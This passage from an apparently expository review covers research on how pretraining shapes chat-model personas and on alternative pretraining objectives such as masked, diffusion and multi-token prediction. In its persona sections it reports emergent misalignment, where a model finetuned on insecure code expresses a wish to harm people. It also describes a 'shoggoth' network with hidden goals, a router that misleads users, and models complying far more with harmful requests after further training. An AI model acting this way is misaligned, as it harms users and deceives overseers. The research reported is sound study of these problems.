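
This comparison matters because a direction from descriptions of Alex might only separate grim passages from pleasant ones, and such a direction would be unlikely to make a character in an everyday dialogue more malicious. But the three directions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, so the model seems to have several overlapping directions for evil rather than one, and which one a researcher finds depends on the text.

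### What survives post-training

The researchers also added the base model's directions to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the chat version. Even directions from very early checkpoints pushed its replies towards the trait, and those from later checkpoints worked better. In a chat the model writes as the Assistant, so these directions can't apply only to characters described in the third person.

During post-training, supervised finetuning weakened only the direction for impoliteness, which makes sense because the demonstrations are polite. Preference tuning then weakened the directions for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

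A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, although it has a different tokenizer and more languages in its training data. Directions worked from the earliest available checkpoint and carried over to the chat version. That checkpoint is 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining, so these results can't confirm the figure of 0.22 percent. Humour was easier to produce than in Olmo. Unlike in Olmo, directions for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the chat version. Sadism grew during training in both models, but indirectness declined only in Olmo.

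Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence that base models encode traits that chat models go on using. Their conclusion that "pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume" goes further than their results support, because a list of four traits doesn't show where the Assistant's particular combination of them comes from.

### Helpful people at the Assistant's end of the axis

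For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the dimension along which roles varied most ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to sober professional ones, such as reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of the professional end, while on the next nine dimensions it was somewhere in the middle.

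They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles:

$$a=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

Next they computed this direction in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models at different strengths. At each strength, the base models wrote 400 continuations of each opening. The openings, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", reveal something about a speaker without identifying one.

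Adding the direction produced more therapists, consultants and other people in supportive jobs, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers were less often outgoing or anxious, while Llama's were less often creative or curious. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant comes mostly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

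The experiment shows what the direction represents in a base model, but it doesn't show that the base model contains an Assistant. Any model that distinguishes consultants from ghosts will have some direction that separates them, and post-training could have placed a new character at one end of it. Even then, the chat model would have inherited something substantial from the base model. In another test, Lu and colleagues ran the chat version of Gemma's answers in the various roles through the base version. The main dimensions along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the two models, so the base model distinguished the roles in much the same way before being trained to play them.

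### Refusals and chatbot text

Base models can refuse harmful requests without any post-training. In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers gave three base models 100 harmful requests, written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48 percent of them on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused 3 percent of harmless requests. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they warn that small changes to a prompt can shift a base model's refusal rate considerably.

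These models may have been trained on chatbot conversations. Two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. Alibaba has also said that it put instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2 and earlier Qwen models.

The third model was Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot transcripts can't be necessary for refusals. People in novels and forums often turn down requests too. Prompting also made the models that Askell and colleagues tested in 2021 more harmless, without any example of a refusal.

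But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The researchers also found signs that LLaMA 1 and Vicuna produced refusals through partly different internal mechanisms, whereas the two newer base models largely shared theirs with their chat versions. One explanation is that the newer base models had learned the chatbot's way of refusing from chatbot text. Another is that LLaMA 1 was a weaker model, since it sometimes only repeated the request. The three models differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

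Open training data makes the problem easier to see but no easier to solve. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the data for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 includes FLAN, a large collection of existing datasets recast as tasks with answers. A base model can learn to respond to instructions from such data without seeing chatbot conversations. The trait directions in Olmo can't have come from the instructions and dialogues added in mid-training, because they appeared trillions of tokens earlier.

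Changing the data is a better test than comparing models. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining text. The later assistant behaved worse when the AIs in those descriptions behaved badly and better when they behaved well, so pretraining text about AI affects the Assistant. But Claude models also sometimes write about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and one that was running a vending machine told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Those habits surely come from text by and about people.

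### The persona selection model and its rivals

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah published a general account of all this, the persona selection model. It claims that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. It builds on "Simulators" and the role-play view, but predicts more specifically that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written the reply in it.

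This fits a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers finetuned a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and its replies in unrelated conversations began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence of a malicious character. The wider effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, which made the same replies consistent with a character who does what people ask.

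A critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers. One of the researchers who proposed it replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and cited a case that is harder to explain away. Training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to answer other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, such as by saying that the United States has 38 states.

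Repetition also weakens the critic's point. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, malicious programmers leave a hole in half of their programs, and careless ones leave a hole in 1 percent. After one insecure program, the chance of malice is 5 percent, but after two in a row from the same person it is 71 percent. Finetuning attributes thousands of such programs to the same Assistant. But if some programmers are so careless that they leave holes in half of their work, even a thousand insecure programs couldn't distinguish them from malicious ones. The only way to tell them apart would then be what the code looks like, and the critic and the author still disagreed roughly about that.

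Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They set out several views of what might influence a chatbot's behaviour besides the Assistant's own traits:

| View | What else affects the output |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing with goals; the network only runs the character |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism that chooses which character answers |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant |
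| Narrative | The kind of story the Assistant is in, such as one where a helpful AI goes bad |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, with alien goals and the Assistant as its mask |

(A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft.)

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or the router might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads its users even though neither character is dishonest, so studying Alice's honesty would not reveal the problem.

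Some evidence counts against the strongest shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued with the technical data at the end of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in that file. This suggests that a post-trained model can still behave like a base model outside a chat, with no sign of goals that it pursues everywhere. But ordinary prompts would be unlikely to reveal a goal that the network acted on only in unusual circumstances.

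Two later studies complicate the picture of the Assistant as one character among many. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of a small chat model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, into features as it answered normally, played an assigned role or wrote a story. At the three layers they examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the characters in stories. An assigned role thus looks more like the Assistant playing a part than like a separate person, which is closer to the actor view. However, only a handful of the features were specific to the Assistant, and more than half of those unique to stories related to starting a story.

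The other study, *Story Imprinting* (2026), finetuned chat models on thousands of very short stories about people. In one set, helpful characters began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. Afterwards the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 percent. The effect largely held for a finetuned base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, when sample dialogues in the prompt set up a helpful or a dismissive speaker.

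The paper suggests that this may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain no AIs and so provide no direct evidence about the Assistant. The conflict seems mild, since if the model represents the Assistant partly as a helpful person, what it learns about helpful people should also apply to the Assistant. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that training picks one fixed character from a set, because the Assistant here seems to share its traits with many similar people.

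### A coin flip on the user's turn

The persona selection model distinguishes the Assistant from the network that generates its text. Marks and colleagues devised a test of this distinction. In the test, a user describes two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide which one the Assistant should do. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to predict the user's next word rather than the Assistant's.

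In one example, a coin flip determined the next task. Heads led to a probability problem about dice, and tails led to a request for help with mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

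Post-training normally computes the loss only on the Assistant's words, so it doesn't directly train the model to predict users. If the Assistant were a character only in its own turns, the coin should have stayed fair.

In September 2026, Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on 13 pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model got 400 prompts, which combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones. Every pair of tasks appeared in both orders and with both assignments of heads and tails, so a liking for the word "heads" or for the first task would cancel out. The bias is then the average of

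$$p(\text{side leading to the harmless task})-p(\text{side leading to the harmful task}),$$

after rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1. The base models were all close to zero, with a mild exception in the largest Qwen model. Most post-trained models were not:

| Post-trained model | Bias | Chance given to the harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62% |
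| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79% |

Larger models generally had a larger bias. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful side, which nobody has explained.

Ai2's published checkpoints for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct show that the bias was about 0.10 in the base model, hardly changed with supervised finetuning and rose to about 0.40 with preference tuning. A parallel version of Olmo that Ai2 trained for long reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. The preference data for the chat version compares ways of behaving in a conversation, while the data for the reasoning version compares the quality of reasoning, so the content of the preferences seems to matter more than the training method.

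The base model's final choice between the two tasks is nearly even, but its earlier layers show a stronger bias. Nguyen applied the network's final step, which turns activations into probabilities, to earlier layers to estimate roughly what the network would predict if it stopped there. In the Olmo base model, the bias rose to 0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through, then fell to 0.10 in the last layers. So pretraining alone had produced some bias towards the harmless task, perhaps because people ask for help with homework far more often than with atrocities, and the last layers mostly cancelled it.

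The bias seems to come from the Assistant rather than from something post-training taught the models about users. Safety training contains many harmful requests, but a model that learned from them what users want would expect the harmful side more often. Finetuning gives stronger evidence. When Nguyen tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had finetuned to give reckless advice about extreme sports or money, the bias turned negative (−0.14 and −0.17), although the users in that training data had made only ordinary requests. Nguyen also asked models which task they would rather do. The more strongly a model rejected a harmful task, the more that task tended to bias the coin flip, with a correlation of 0.62 across tasks in six models.

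These results are hard to reconcile with the strictest operating-system view, in which the post-trained network is still a neutral predictor simulating one character. Two explanations remain. The Assistant's traits may carry over into how the model represents other speakers, as Marks and colleagues had already proposed. Or post-training may have given preferences to the predictor as a whole, so that it can no longer be clearly separated from the character. The persona selection model would hold in the first case but need serious revision in the second. Nguyen suggests repeating the test on models trained to play very different characters, to see whether the coin's bias changes with the character.

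### Building a persona in from the start

If post-training mostly refines characters from pretraining, a developer could try putting the right character into the pretraining text. Minder and colleagues did this in August 2026. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had a Qwen model use it to write first-person comments on training documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and they inserted each one at a random point in its document, after a special marker. About 10 percent of documents received a comment. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful and half from harmless ones. The comments made up 0.55 percent of all training tokens.

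The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some on the same comments only in the last stage, and some on none. All then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's replies used the same marker and expressed the same values.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone has faked the results of a trial of a life-saving drug, and has to choose between reporting it and keeping the drug available. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of reading the comments from the beginning:

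| Comparison | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than with late comments | about 4 | 19 |
| Fewer risky choices than with no comments | about 2 | 18 |
| More correct answers on hard constitution questions than with late comments | about 7 | 14 |

Models that read the comments late resisted attempts to make them produce harmful answers at least as well as models that read them early.

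The persona from pretraining also persisted in the finished assistant. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models trained on comments throughout pretraining still cited that article, at 21 percent of the usual rate on average. Models trained without comments never cited it, because nothing in their training mentioned it.

This depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training attaches the Assistant to the character from pretraining. Most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when they used the original answers from public conversation datasets instead of replies in the character's style. So a model can learn a character in pretraining without using it as the Assistant.

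Minder and colleagues say their results support the persona selection model, but their conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining" is too strong. Their post-training was a single stage of supervised finetuning, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and *Story Imprinting* shows that a few thousand stories can change an assistant's preferences long after pretraining. Minder and colleagues also used small models and scored them on the probabilities they gave to fixed options, not on their behavior. The growing advantage is promising, but the two sizes of model also differ in how much text they were trained on, so it isn't clear whether model size or the amount of text caused the growth.

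Further training also weakened the binding. Training on 60,000 chemistry lessons made every model less faithful to the constitution, though those that had read the comments from the start remained more faithful than the others. The share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and reading the comments early did not clearly limit this increase. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the share back to about 2 percent.

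## What changes when the pretraining objective changes

Minder and colleagues changed the pretraining text but kept the next-token loss. Researchers can also change the loss. A new loss often comes with a different network or extra computation, so the most useful studies train every model on the same text and report what else differed.

If networks learned perfectly, many of these changes would make no difference, because the rules of probability allow a text to be built up in any order:

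$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2).$$

A perfect model trained to predict text from right to left would give every document the same probability as a perfect next-token model, so it would follow a question about hens with another question just as often. Real networks differ because each loss trains some predictions and not others.

### Filling in blanks

Google's BERT (2018) popularised masked-word prediction. The training program hides some of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

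$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}}).$$

Such a model might fill the blank in "The kettle is ___." with "boiling". It has no natural way to continue a prompt, because it only fills blanks and predicts each one separately. For example, if the text is "The flight landed in ___ ___.", "New Delhi" and "Buenos Aires" may both be likely, and the model could produce "New Aires". Developers mostly finetune these models to classify, label or search text.

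The best comparison with next-token training appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, in the same order. They then finetuned each model on 12 datasets. These are the average scores out of 100 for the largest models, with 40 percent of tokens hidden in masked training:

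| Task | Next-token training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Searching documents | 78.7 | 80.0 |

After 2,000 of the 42,000 training steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model led the masked model 47.8 to 30.6 on search, but by step 40,000 the masked model led 79.3 to 76.1. The next-token model probably led early because every token contributes to its loss, while only 40 percent contribute to the masked loss. Training on next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masked prediction for the rest gave better results than masked prediction throughout.

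The study holds the data fixed but changes the network's attention along with the loss. During pretraining, the next-token models could use only earlier tokens, while the masked models could use tokens on both sides. Every model could use both sides during finetuning, but this lasted at most 1,000 steps, and some of the next-token models may not have adapted in that time. On one of the three question-answering datasets, the largest next-token model scored 4.9 and the masked model scored 56.0. On another, the scores were closer, at 70.5 and 79.9. None of the tests required the models to generate text.

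Span corruption, which Google used for its T5 models in 2019, hides short runs of tokens. The network writes out the missing text $y$ in order:

$$L_{\text{span}}=-\sum_t\ln p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x_{\text{visible}}).$$

Each missing token now depends on the ones before it, so the model can rule out "Aires" after "New". A plain prompt has no gap for such a model to fill, but a user can get a continuation by adding a blank at the end.

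Fill-in-the-middle training changes the data but keeps the next-token loss. The training program cuts a document into three parts, moves the middle part to the end, and adds markers to show the rearrangement. The model then predicts the middle from the text on both sides of it, which is useful for inserting a line into existing code. If a prompt has no markers, the model continues it like any other base model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that rearranging half of the documents this way did not noticeably harm ordinary left-to-right prediction.

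### Text diffusion

Text diffusion turns masked prediction into a way of writing whole texts. For each training text, the program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$, so the network learns to work with anything from a few blanks to nothing but blanks. The loss is

$$L_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb E_t\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\in M}-\ln p(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}})\Big].$$

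At $t=0.4$, the program hides on average two of the five tokens in "The kettle is boiling.", and dividing the loss by 0.4 makes up for the three it leaves visible.

To write, the program places a row of blanks after the prompt. The network predicts every blank, the program keeps the most confident predictions, and the network predicts the rest again. Filling several blanks at once is fast, but it brings back the risk of mismatched words like "New Aires".

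A diffusion model without post-training should still behave as a base model. It has learned from the same documents as an autoregressive model, so it may fill the blanks after a question with an answer or with more questions. Unlike an autoregressive model, the basic version can't write texts of arbitrary length. Its training inputs also look less like prompts. As *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, standard training hides tokens throughout the text, whereas a user's prompt has no blanks.

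The main argument against text diffusion has been its cost. A widely cited 2025 study found that it needed about 16 times as much computation as next-token training to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models on the same collection of text to see how much of this gap newer methods remove:

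| Version of text diffusion | Computation needed, relative to next-token training |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, usual scoring | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they fill blanks | 12.8 times |
| Text written in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate layers for finished and unfinished text | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with separate layers | 4.6 times |
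| Blocks of 4, with separate layers | 3.0 times |

The second row involves no new training. The usual score is equivalent to averaging the loss over every order in which the blanks could be filled, including orders the models would never use. Scoring the models in the order they do use is fairer, and it removes more than a quarter of the measured penalty.

The other improvements come partly from making diffusion more like next-token prediction. A diffusion model that writes in blocks finishes each block before starting the next, so it writes the blocks from left to right. With blocks of one token, it would be a next-token model. Wang and colleagues take the benefit of blocks as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a network learn language. Models with lower loss generally had higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks, and next-token models scored highest.

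Most of these experiments used no more than $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of what it took to train the larger Olmo 3 model. A further test with three times as much computation reproduced the gap in loss almost exactly, but that is still far below the scale of current models.

The comparison also favours next-token training because it assumes plentiful new text. Wang and colleagues mention two studies in which developers trained on the same text many times, and diffusion eventually overtook next-token prediction. This is plausibly because diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so a repeated document still gives the network new predictions to make.

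The largest published diffusion language models avoid much of the compute needed to train from scratch. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion models to 100 billion parameters by converting models already trained on next-token prediction. This shows that large diffusion models can work, but not that training one from scratch would be an efficient use of compute.

### Several tokens at once, and larger units

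Multi-token prediction keeps the usual next-token output and adds others that predict tokens further ahead. With $K$ extra outputs, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{next}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on the token $k$ places after the next one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra predictions count. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 all use some form of it.

A model trained this way continues prompts as usual. Its extra outputs can draft a few tokens, which the next-token output then checks, and the program keeps only the drafts that pass. This speeds up generation without changing the distribution the text is sampled from. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) reports a speed-up of about 1.7 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

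The effect on quality is smaller and less consistent. Teoh trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the same 31.5 billion tokens of web text, adding three outputs for the methods that use them. The last three rows show scores after finetuning on code or mathematics with the ordinary next-token loss.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Teoh's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
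| Average of eight benchmarks | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| Programming problems solved within 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

Standard multi-token training made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token and slightly better at programming. The programming test has only 164 problems, and the three scores correspond to 64, 67 and 72 solved. The multi-token models also used about 26 percent more computation per token, so a next-token model trained for longer might have matched their programming scores.

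Teoh traces the weaker predictions to noise in the training signal. Suppose an extra output, predicting several tokens ahead, gives "boiling" a probability of 0.1. Once the model has read the words in between, its next-token output gives "boiling" 0.25. If the word is "boiling", the early prediction was 0.9 too low. Of this, 0.15 is the gap between the early and later predictions, and 0.75 is the gap between the later prediction and the outcome. The early output can learn to close the first gap, but much of the second is chance. In Teoh's measurements, the second part made up about 80 percent of the extra signal reaching the shared layers. The corrected version removes that part from the signal to those layers and trains the early predictions to match the later ones.

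Some researchers want models to predict larger units of meaning than tokens. The largest test so far is the Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters based on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its first 16 layers process tokens as usual. The model then averages the vectors of every four tokens into a "concept" $c_m$, and eight further layers predict the next concept, $\hat c_m$, from the earlier ones. The last 16 layers use that prediction to help choose the next token. The loss combines three terms:

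$$L=L_{\text{next}}+\alpha\,\overline{\lVert \hat c_m-c_m\rVert^2}+\beta L_{\text{code}}.$$

The middle term is the mean squared error of the predicted concepts. The last term trains a set of reference vectors from which the model builds its predictions. The word "concept" is used loosely here, because a block of four tokens can end in the middle of a phrase. The model still generates one token at a time, and without post-training it is a base model.

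After the main training run on 5.73 trillion tokens, the model with concept layers averaged 49.0 across the benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for the original Olmo. On GSM8K it scored 45.3, compared with Olmo's 39.3. But it also has more parameters and extra connections between layers, and it was trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. Shorter runs with a common training recipe help to separate these causes. In those runs, adding the concept layers lowered the loss, adding the connections lowered it again, and training with the concept loss as well lowered it a little more. An ordinary Olmo with as many parameters still had a slightly lower loss, though it needed more computation. The objective therefore accounts for only part of the improvement over Olmo.

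The advantage shrank to 0.6 points after mid-training, and the model fell slightly behind on code. Of the three versions of mid-training the team tried, those with lower training loss did worse on benchmarks, which is another reason not to judge an objective by its loss alone.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts. Strong models can usually make the same inference when the fact is in the prompt, so the problem is with retrieving facts from the weights.

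If the name always comes before the description in the training text, a high $p(\text{description}\mid\text{name})$ lowers the next-token loss, but $p(\text{name}\mid\text{description})$ doesn't affect it. A prompt that starts with the description is unlike anything in the corpus, so a model can have a very low loss and still fail on it. Multi-token prediction shouldn't help, because it still predicts only tokens that come after the context.

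Losses that use context from both sides do help with the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) suggested that they might, because a model such as GLM, which learns to fill in missing spans of text, can use the text both before and after a gap. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which part of the training matters. They trained models on many facts stated in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible, and tested them on facts that had appeared in only one direction.

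| Facts | Next-token | Masked | Next-token, with a masked copy first | Either masked method, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that training has to make the model predict the name from the description at least some of the time, because seeing both sides isn't enough. The fourth column shows that the next-token loss can do this too. Each training text there contains the fact with a part blanked out, followed by the complete fact, which the model predicts from left to right. The masked and next-token models in the last two rows differ in size and earlier training, so their scores don't show which method is better.

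Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse. The two sets of activations were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored two separate facts instead of one that works in both directions, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

This makes it puzzling that masked training on "A is B" helps with "B is A" at all, since hiding A gives practice at filling a blank before B, and the reverse question has the blank after B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trace the transfer to the network's structure. In a one-layer model, a visible token B adds

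$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for putting A in the blank. The number $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two stand. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much attention the blank at position $i$ pays to B at position $j$. Training on one order raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the other order uses the same number. A next-token model trained on "A is B" raises $Y_{B,A}$ instead, which is no use for getting from B to A. The proofs cover only one layer and rest on assumptions about attention, but Jeon and colleagues found patterns consistent with them in two large diffusion models.

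Changing the data can also reduce the reversal curse without changing the loss. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. With the same total computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, since most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 percent by changing the finetuning data.

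The loss itself is not biased toward one reading direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained on fully reversed text learned about as well as ordinary ones. A model trained on reversed text should have the opposite problem, recalling the name from the description more easily than the description from the name. So the reversal curse comes from combining a one-way loss with facts that appear in one order, and changing either can fix it.

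### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

In the second failure, the training text does contain the right prediction, but the network doesn't learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task from graphs in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. Here is a small example with three paths:

- 5 → 31 → 64 → 8
- 5 → 12 → 40 → 77
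- 5 → 26 → 90 → 3

The prompt lists the nine links in random order, such as "40 to 77" and "5 to 31", and then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 8. The answer is 5, 31, 64, 8. A person could solve this easily by working backwards, because only 64 leads to 8, only 31 leads to 64, and 5 leads to 31.

During training, the model predicts each number with the correct earlier numbers in front of it:

| Number to predict | Correct numbers already given | Easiest way to predict it |
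|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5 | Work back from 8 through 64 |
| 64 | 5, 31 | Find the link that starts at 31 |
| 8 | 5, 31, 64 | Find the link that starts at 64 |

The last two predictions need only a lookup, which a network learns quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the network has learned it, predicting those two numbers no longer trains the network to work backwards. Only predicting 31 does, and a procedure with several steps is hard to learn from that prediction alone. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 possible procedures, and the prediction improves only when all five steps are right.

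On a new graph, a network that has learned only the shortcut picks one of the three paths at random and follows it perfectly. Its loss is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, on the first choice and close to zero on the other two numbers. The average loss is only 0.37, even though two-thirds of its answers end in the wrong place.

The experiments match this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. All three fit the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking a path at random. When given a wrong first step, they nearly always followed that path to its end.

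Here the model's first choice is a guess that it never learned to make well. This differs from the worry, discussed earlier, that small errors build up as a model writes.

Two changes to the training helped. One was to have the models write the path backwards, from 8 to 5, with the ordinary next-token loss. Each number then requires only a lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The other was to replace the correct earlier numbers with meaningless placeholders, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, which is a form of multi-token prediction. The shortcut no longer works, and finding 64, which is one step back from the goal, helps the model find 31. The models' predictions of the later numbers did become accurate first.

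The placeholder method worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently. The multi-token loss in current models covers only the next few tokens, so it would probably help only with short paths. Text diffusion should help in principle, because it sometimes hides the entire path and sometimes reveals the later numbers but not the first.

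The training text in this task gives the answer without the working. If each example included the backward search before the answer, the next-token loss would train every step of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that written steps can make such problems learnable, but much ordinary text also leaves them out. They suggest that a novelist may need to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book, and that a model could learn to write resolutions that follow from the earlier chapters without learning to plan those chapters. They have not tested this conjecture.

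Ordinary text is also easier to learn from gradually than these graphs. A model learning to write "an" before "accountant", as in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, can improve in small steps, because even a rough guess at the coming noun makes "an" easier to predict. In the graph task, a half-correct search doesn't help at all. The graph result therefore shows that next-token training can fail to teach a simple plan, but not how often this happens on real documents.

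### Rewarding reasoning during pretraining

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, but some researchers have tried to use it on pretraining text. The model writes out reasoning, predicts what comes next in a document and receives a reward if the prediction is right. The document contains the answers, so nobody has to write problems. Wu and colleagues list several such attempts, including Zelikman and colleagues (2024) and Dong and colleagues (2025).

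If the model skips the reasoning, this becomes very similar to ordinary pretraining. Wu and colleagues show that the next-token loss is equivalent to drawing one token $a$ from the model's distribution $\pi$ and giving it the reward

$$r(a)=\begin{cases}1/\pi(a) & \text{if } a \text{ is the token that came next,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

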